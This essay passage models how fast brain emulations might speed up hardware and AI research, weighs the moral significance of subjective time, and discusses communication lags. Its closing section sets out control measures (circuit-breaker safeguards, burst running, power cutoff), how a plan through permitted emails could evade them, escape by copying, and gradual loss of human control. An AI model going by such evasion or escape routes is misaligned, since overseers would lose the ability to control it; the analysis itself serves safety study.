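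$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

The left-hand equation adds machines as fast as the money can buy them. The right-hand one makes computing improve in proportion to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set $A$ so that the price of computing halves every four years with the original community, and every two years once the community has doubled. Together the equations give

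$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}(c^2 - 1) + R$$

Because of the $c^2$, the community grows to infinity in a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community ($R = 1$), it reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait only about five times as long.

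Solomonoff didn't believe that growth would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, had arrived in time. For the 11-year case, he predicted growth by a factor of at least 100.

Even that assumes that a community twice the size makes progress twice as fast, with nobody duplicating anyone's work. In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that large machines might do better still, because the parts of one machine can share ideas in far more detail than two scientists talking. That might be true of a machine designed to share ideas this way, but not of a group of emulated people.

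### Waiting for the factory

Both versions leave out the time it takes to build anything. Suppose instead that each generation needs 1.5 subjective years of design and 0.5 calendar years of manufacture. Faster minds shorten the design but not the manufacture, so $n$ doublings take

$$T_n = 3\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right) + 0.5\,n \text{ years}$$

| Doublings | Final speed factor | Everything speeds up | Only design speeds up | Nothing speeds up |
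|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 4.1 years | 6 years |
| 7 | 128 | 4.0 years | 6.5 years | 14 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 years | 8.0 years | 20 years |
| 20 | About a million | 4.0 years | 13.0 years | 40 years |

With the delay, speed stays finite. After the first few generations, design takes almost no time and speed doubles every six months, the length of the manufacturing step. That is still four times the rate of the old trend, which doubled speed every two years. On these assumptions, emulations would pass a speed factor of 100 after about six and a half years, less than half the time the old trend would need.

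The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. Designing a leading processor takes roughly two to four years. Each wafer then spends about three months or more in the factory, where it goes through hundreds of steps. If an existing plant can make the new design, the delay might be only a few months, but a new plant takes far longer. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the manufacturing and construction cycles behind better hardware as "years-long".

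If every doubling needed a new plant that took four years to build, fast designers would make slower progress than the chip industry does today. Chip makers avoid this by starting the next plant while they are still using the last one, and emulations could do the same. But someone would then have to choose much of the plant's equipment years before the chip designs existed.

Fast designers might also skip hardware generations. At a speed factor of 16, half a year of manufacture lasts eight subjective years, enough to design five further doublings. If the designers could go straight to the fifth, the next machine would be 32 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Speed would still be finite at every date, because each jump takes at least half a year, but it could grow far more quickly than in the table.

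Whether fast minds could speed up their own hardware depends on how much engineers learn from making each generation of chips. Engineers can check a chip's logic in software, but they find many faults in a manufacturing process only by running it.

### The view from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the artificial intelligence theorist Marcus Hutter considers a society of minds whose virtual world speeds up with them. Its members notice no change, because their thoughts, clocks and surroundings all speed up equally. People outside see more activity per second, but if they slowed down a recording, they would see an ordinary society, no cleverer than before.

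Hutter's argument shows that speed alone doesn't produce greater intelligence, but outsiders can still benefit from the speed. If the society needs a century of its own time to prove a theorem, people outside get the proof in a year.

The speed explosion would look much less dramatic to the society's members. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling takes them two subjective years, and they never reach the infinite speed that outsiders expect after four years. If manufacturing takes half a year, a generation takes $1.5 + 0.5s$ subjective years at a speed factor of $s$. That is two years at the start, but more than 65 at a factor of 128. By then, outsiders would see chips improving four times as fast as they used to, while the designers waited most of a lifetime for each new machine.

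### More thinking, the same computers

Most recent work on feedback loops leaves out chips because software can improve without waiting for a factory. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use an improved AI system for the next round of research almost immediately. They write about AI that does AI research, but emulations raise the same question of how much faster research would go if the amount of thinking grew a hundredfold while the computing power available for experiments stayed the same.

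Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort $F$ as

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is computing for experiments, $L$ is labour, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of each. If the two start out equal in amount and weight, and labour then grows a hundredfold, research effort grows by these factors:

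| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

An elasticity of 0.5 reproduces Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise. Whitfill and Wu show that a runaway is then possible only if new ideas become easier to find so quickly that human researchers would have started one on their own. They consider this fairly implausible. A runaway is also possible if the elasticity is above 1.

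The elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, $\sigma$, has been estimated from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If one simply compares computing with labour, substitution looks easy, and the estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58.

But the largest AI models also grew enormously, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the largest models. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding thinkers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

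The data can't show which of these answers is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that computing for research was always a third of computing for training. A different way of calculating the price of computing lowers even the optimistic estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't address the problem, but it warns that its model leaves out bottlenecks in experimental computing.

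Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how close AI companies are to progress that speeds up by itself, without more people or chips. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They roughly estimate that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent for progress to speed up in this way. They put the current figure at 9 per cent, by taking the fourfold gain from AI that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey and spreading it over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since early 2025. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

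So the loop is probably too weak at present, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues are more inclined to expect a runaway once AI does all of the research. They cite estimates that software efficiency in three areas of AI grows by 1.2 to 1.9 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in research effort. Any figure above 1 makes progress accelerate if nothing else limits it. Cunningham and colleagues use exactly 1, so much of the disagreement is about the value of this figure, which nobody has measured well.

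### Faster software on the same chips

Emulations could speed themselves up in the same way, by writing better simulation software for the chips they already have. They would also avoid a delay that AI companies face. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until it has been trained. An emulation wouldn't need retraining. Its owner could pause it, load its saved state into the improved program and restart it.

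The gains would run out quickly, however, if the software had to keep running the same brain model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can only double once more. On the machine of 20,000 H100s, perfect use of memory bandwidth would raise the emulation's speed from one to three times real time to roughly ten times. After those two to three doublings, the emulation would again need more or better chips to run faster.

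Larger gains would require a simpler brain model. The emulated engineers could test some changes on a small patch of cortex, using little hardware. But the traffic between thousands of chips and any damage to a person's memory or judgement would appear only in a full-size emulation. The final tests would therefore take up a whole machine that could otherwise run another engineer.

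## Life at high speed and dealings with slower people

An emulated engineer running at 100 times real time lives a hundred subjective years in one calendar year. How those years feel matters to the engineer and to anyone deciding what people owe to fast minds or how to supervise them, though it makes little difference to the design of the next chip.

### Does a fast mind experience more?

If an emulation's virtual surroundings speed up with it, a subjective hour should seem like an ordinary hour. The dispute is over whether one clock hour at a speed factor of 100 contains a hundred times as much experience as an hour of ordinary life, and so a hundred times as much pleasure or pain.

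A program goes through the same states in the same order at any clock speed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that models of digital computation include the number of steps but not how long each one takes. If experience depends only on the computation, the same simulated day contains as much experience on a fast machine as on a slow one.

Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, poses a puzzle about sped-up experience. Alice feels constant pleasure for an hour. Bob feels the same for two hours, the second a repeat of the first. Chuck has Bob's stream of experience at double speed, so he lives for only one hour. Pruss assumes that identical streams are equally good at any speed, which makes Chuck's life as good as Bob's. Yet at every instant Chuck seems to feel what Alice feels, and for as long as she does. If pleasure comes in separate pieces, as the title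 states, Chuck can fit twice as many into his hour as Alice does into hers.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also favour subjective time as the measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. By this measure, an emulation running 100 times faster than a person would suffer as much in an hour of pain as the person would in four days. A four-year prison sentence would last 400 subjective years if the court counted calendar years, but would end in about two weeks if it counted subjective ones. Shulman and Bostrom add that an emulation could buy extra subjective years by paying for faster hardware. People get far less extra life for their money, so fast minds might have an unusually strong claim on resources.

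In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen thinks the case for subjective time is much weaker than it looks. Beliefs about duration don't matter, since someone in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five. The feeling of time passing might matter, so he examines two theories of what that feeling is.

Time seems to slow down in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour remembered a few seconds as about five minutes. One theory is that thoughts speed up in an emergency, so outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving faster.

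The other theory treats experience as a series of separate frames, like a film, and says that an event feels longer if it fills more frames. There is some evidence for frames. People watching a spinning disc in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wagon wheels do in films. But it isn't obvious why cutting a minute of pain into more frames would make it worse. Mogensen's most general explanation is that there might be gaps without any experience between the frames, and that a faster mind might have shorter gaps. If a frame lasts $x$ milliseconds and a gap $y$, closing the gaps completely multiplies the pain by

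$$1 + \frac{y}{x}$$

Pain would be a hundred times worse at a speed factor of 100 only if ordinary people were unconscious for 99 per cent of their waking lives. Even then, it would be worse because it filled more clock time, not because it filled more subjective time.

Defenders of subjective time often reply that we care how intense a pain feels, whatever the temperature of the stove that caused it, so we shouldn't measure the pain's length by the clock either. *The Subject in Subjective Time* objects that this analogy ignores the idea that time matters because it tells us how much of an experience there is. In his post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, which summarises his paper, Mogensen says that the stove's temperature corresponds to how long the hand touches it. He thinks the length of the burning sensation is what matters, and a clock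 can measure that.

Many people find a thought experiment more persuasive than any of these theories. In it, probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Somebody then simulates her life several times, including once over decades and once in under an hour. Each copy has the same experiences, and none can tell how fast it is running, so each life seems equally good.

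Mogensen answers that calling two experiences indistinguishable requires matching up their moments. Matching them by clock time makes Simone's lives differ at almost every moment, and matching them by subjective time assumes the conclusion. If any one-to-one matching is allowed, one second of constant pain is indistinguishable from two seconds of the same pain, which is surely worse, because each moment $t$ in the shorter pain can pair with $2t$ in the longer one.

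His example works better for a continuous mind than for a program. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, one modelled second of pain takes 10,000 steps and two seconds take 20,000, so the steps can't be matched one to one. A fast run and a slow run of the same second both take 10,000. Counting steps therefore correctly makes two seconds of pain more than one, and still treats Simone's copies alike. But halving the time step would double the count, presumably without doubling the pain, and nobody knows whether experience comes in discrete pieces.

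Measuring an experience by clock time also has problems. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* quotes a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Shiller about a computation that somebody pauses for 1,000 years, halfway through an experience. It would be odd to say that the experience lasts a thousand years. A reader of Mogensen's post extends this to slow processors, arguing that a slow run is a long series of tiny pauses, because lowering the clock speed mostly lengthens the wait between steps. If pauses don't make an experience longer, Simone's slow copies feel no more than her fast ones. The argument is weaker for an emulation that runs faster because it has extra chips, since the work inside each step then also takes less time.

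Mogensen puts the chance of morally important differences in the rate of experience between animal species at 10 to 30 per cent; Jason Schukraft had earlier put it at 70. Mogensen would also give fast digital minds much less weight. Even so, at a speed-up of 100, someone who thought it 20 per cent likely that subjective time counts, and weighted the two possibilities by their probability, would treat an emulation's hour of pain as about 21 hours. If a fault caused the emulation distress all night before anyone noticed, the distress would last a subjective month.

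### A century of work in one head

A human mind running a hundred times faster would have time for a century of work each year, but it might not be able to use it. The same synapses take part in many memories, so new learning can disturb old memories, and nobody has lived long enough to show how a brain copes after 150 years. Storage space is probably not the first problem. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people add about two bits per second to their long-term memory. Over a century of 16-hour days, that comes to some 4 billion bits, and a human brain has about 40,000 synapses for each of them.

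Loss of flexibility may come sooner. People get slower at solving unfamiliar problems from early adulthood, even while their knowledge keeps growing. Some of this slowing comes from ageing cells and blood vessels, which an emulation needn't copy. Some may come from experience itself, as habits that suited one job get in the way of the next, and an emulation that learns would have the same trouble. Faster minds also more quickly use up what Sandberg calls a "change budget", the amount of change a person or organisation can absorb without becoming something else.

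Hanson expects an emulation to need to retire after about a subjective century. At a factor of 100, that is one calendar year, so the speed-up argument requires each copy to work a full career, with no margin. If the useful span is only 50 subjective years, every copy will have to retire after six months.

A century on one subject might also be unbearable. Prisoners in solitary confinement often deteriorate within weeks, though a few hermits have chosen decades alone. A group of a hundred copies would at least have company, even though they would all start with the same memories. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the designers of digital minds could weaken the mechanisms behind boredom. They also warn that radical changes to human psychology risk destroying personal identity, which is a serious objection for an emulation. Boredom is also useful, because a researcher who never tired of a hopeless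 approach might spend forty years on it.

The simplest remedy for a tired emulation is rest. At a speed-up of 100, a two-week holiday takes less than three and a half hours of ordinary time. Pausing the emulation would use less computing power but wouldn't help, because the brain would be just as tired when it resumed.

An emulation's owner could also restart it from an earlier saved state. *The Age of Em* says that emulations can afford to save archive copies at least every five subjective minutes, which is every three seconds of real time at a speed-up of 100. That assumes far cheaper storage than today's. At current prices, an owner would have to save rarely or store only what had changed since the last save. But a single copy from the end of training would be enough to start again with a fresh worker.

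Restarting an emulation from the end of its training erases everything it has learned since. Suppose it works for 25 subjective years before each restart, so that four stints fill a century. If each newcomer spends three years on its predecessor's notes, reading takes up nine of the hundred years, which is tolerable. The larger loss is that notes rarely convey a feel for which approaches are worth trying, and that no mind in the series can pursue a thought for longer than 25 years. The newcomer would still be well informed about the outside world, where only three months pass during each stint.

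Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often and run the newest edition on the same hardware. These workers would have adult minds and could live very long lives, but most would exist only briefly. If dying young is a great loss to someone who could have lived long, replacing workers this way might do enormous harm. Shulman and Bostrom say this loss could give such minds a strong claim to the resources they need to go on living.

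### Talking across the gap

At a speed factor of 100, everything outside takes a hundred times as long:

| What the emulation waits for | Clock time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| A signal across an ocean and back | 70 milliseconds | 7 seconds |
| One second of speech | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| A ten-minute phone call | 10 minutes | Nearly 17 hours |
| A reply to an email the next day | 1 day | Over three months |

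An emulation running a hundred times faster than a human speaker wouldn't hear a voice if it listened directly. A man's voice vibrates about 120 times a second. To the emulation, that would be about one vibration a second, far below the lowest note people can hear. Software would have to record each sentence and play it back at the emulation's pace.

The outside world would also look dark. Sandberg points out that a fast sensor collects less light in each sample, which makes its picture dim and noisy. At a hundredfold speed-up, full daylight would seem about as bright as an office, and an office about as bright as a street at night. A desktop computer running at three billion cycles a second would seem as slow as one from around 1990.

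A fast mind therefore needs virtual surroundings that run as fast as it does. To show 60 images per subjective second, a computer must draw 6,000 per clock second and finish each in a sixth of a millisecond. Simple scenes would make this easier, and the extra hardware would be small compared with the million or so chips that run the brain. An emulation that wanted a physical body would need a tiny one because, according to *The Age of Em*, the body that feels natural to control shrinks in proportion to speed. At a factor of 100, a person 1.8 metres tall would become 18 millimetres tall.

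A person at ordinary speed would seem almost motionless to a fast emulation. Sandberg says that the slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other. Organisations already sideline people who are slow to reply. He mentions Hanson's forecast of a society divided into layers by speed as an extreme case of this.

Distance would also make it harder for fast emulations to talk to each other. By Hanson's standard for virtual meetings, two emulations running 100 times faster than people would have to be within 150 kilometres of each other. Across an ocean, they would experience a lag of seven seconds, almost three times as long as the lag on a call to the Moon.

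An obvious objection is that a fast mind could slow down whenever it needed to talk. *The Age of Em* agrees that emulations could change speed by changing hardware. The cost in thinking time is small, since an hour a day at human speed takes up only about 4 per cent of the emulation's calendar time. It saves money, too, because on today's chips an hour of listening at full speed would cost 30 to 90 times as much as an hour on a smaller machine in real time. (Moving petabytes of brain data between the machines would take some time as well.)

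So fast minds could slow down to talk to slow ones, and Hanson's layers needn't be sealed off from each other. But an emulation that slowed down only for conversations would still experience long gaps between them. A friend who calls every evening would remember yesterday's talk well, but for the emulation it would be more than three months old, with a great deal of work and other company since. Its fast colleagues would also get through four days of work during every hour it spent on the phone.

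### Who controls whom

Supervisors would have the same trouble keeping up as friends. Sandberg describes a "cybernetic gap", when computers act faster than anyone can control them, and an "ethical gap", when they outpace the people who decide what they should do. Delay alone can make control fail. Someone steering a boat by old information corrects for where it was, turns too far, and then has to correct again. If a group ran 100 times faster than people, each weekly report to its manager would cover almost two subjective years. If a parliament took two years to pass a law about such groups, their members would live through two subjective centuries before it passed.

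Sandberg compares this problem to an empire losing a province because rebels can raise an army before troops arrive from the capital. Empires dealt with this by giving local governors the power to respond. The equivalent here would be an automatic safeguard, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. Such safeguards act quickly enough, but they stop only events that somebody described in advance, and Sandberg warns that they can create a false sense of security. For example, a program that cut the power whenever an emulation opened a forbidden connection would miss a plan carried out through permitted emails.

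Governments could also limit speed directly, as some exchanges do by delaying orders. Owners might run a group in bursts and pause it while people check the results. If the group ran for one hour and people then checked its work for 24, it would do 100 hours of thinking in 25, an effective speed factor of 4. Other emulations could check much faster, and a fast enough controller can keep a fast system stable. But people would then have to trust the checkers, who might share the workers' blind spots if both were copied from the same person.

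Slower people would still own the hardware. One emulation running 100 times faster than a person might draw 700 megawatts on today's chips, so somebody at a power station could stop it, and a paused mind can't resist. It couldn't easily escape either. Copying its 5.4 petabytes over a very fast connection of 100 billion bits per second would take five days, and the copy would need tens of thousands of chips at the other end. A group of fast minds trying to influence events would also have to wait for news of them like everyone else, because, as Sandberg stresses, no decision can sensibly come before the facts it rests on.

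That makes a sudden seizure of power by the first emulations hard to imagine. A slow loss of control is easier to imagine, because their owner might not want to switch them off. A company that depended on the group's work for its income would have strong reasons to keep the emulations running, even as its managers understood less of that work each month. When a person stops to think for ten seconds in a negotiation, an emulation running 100 times faster gets nearly 17 minutes to prepare its answer, and 99 colleagues can help. Cheaper and smaller hardware would also make escape easier.

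Emulations are also at risk from whoever controls their hardware. *The Age of Em* predicts that most of them will fear "mind-theft", because a thief could enslave or torture a stolen copy. A copy running 100 times faster than a person would experience 200 days of captivity between Friday evening and Sunday evening.
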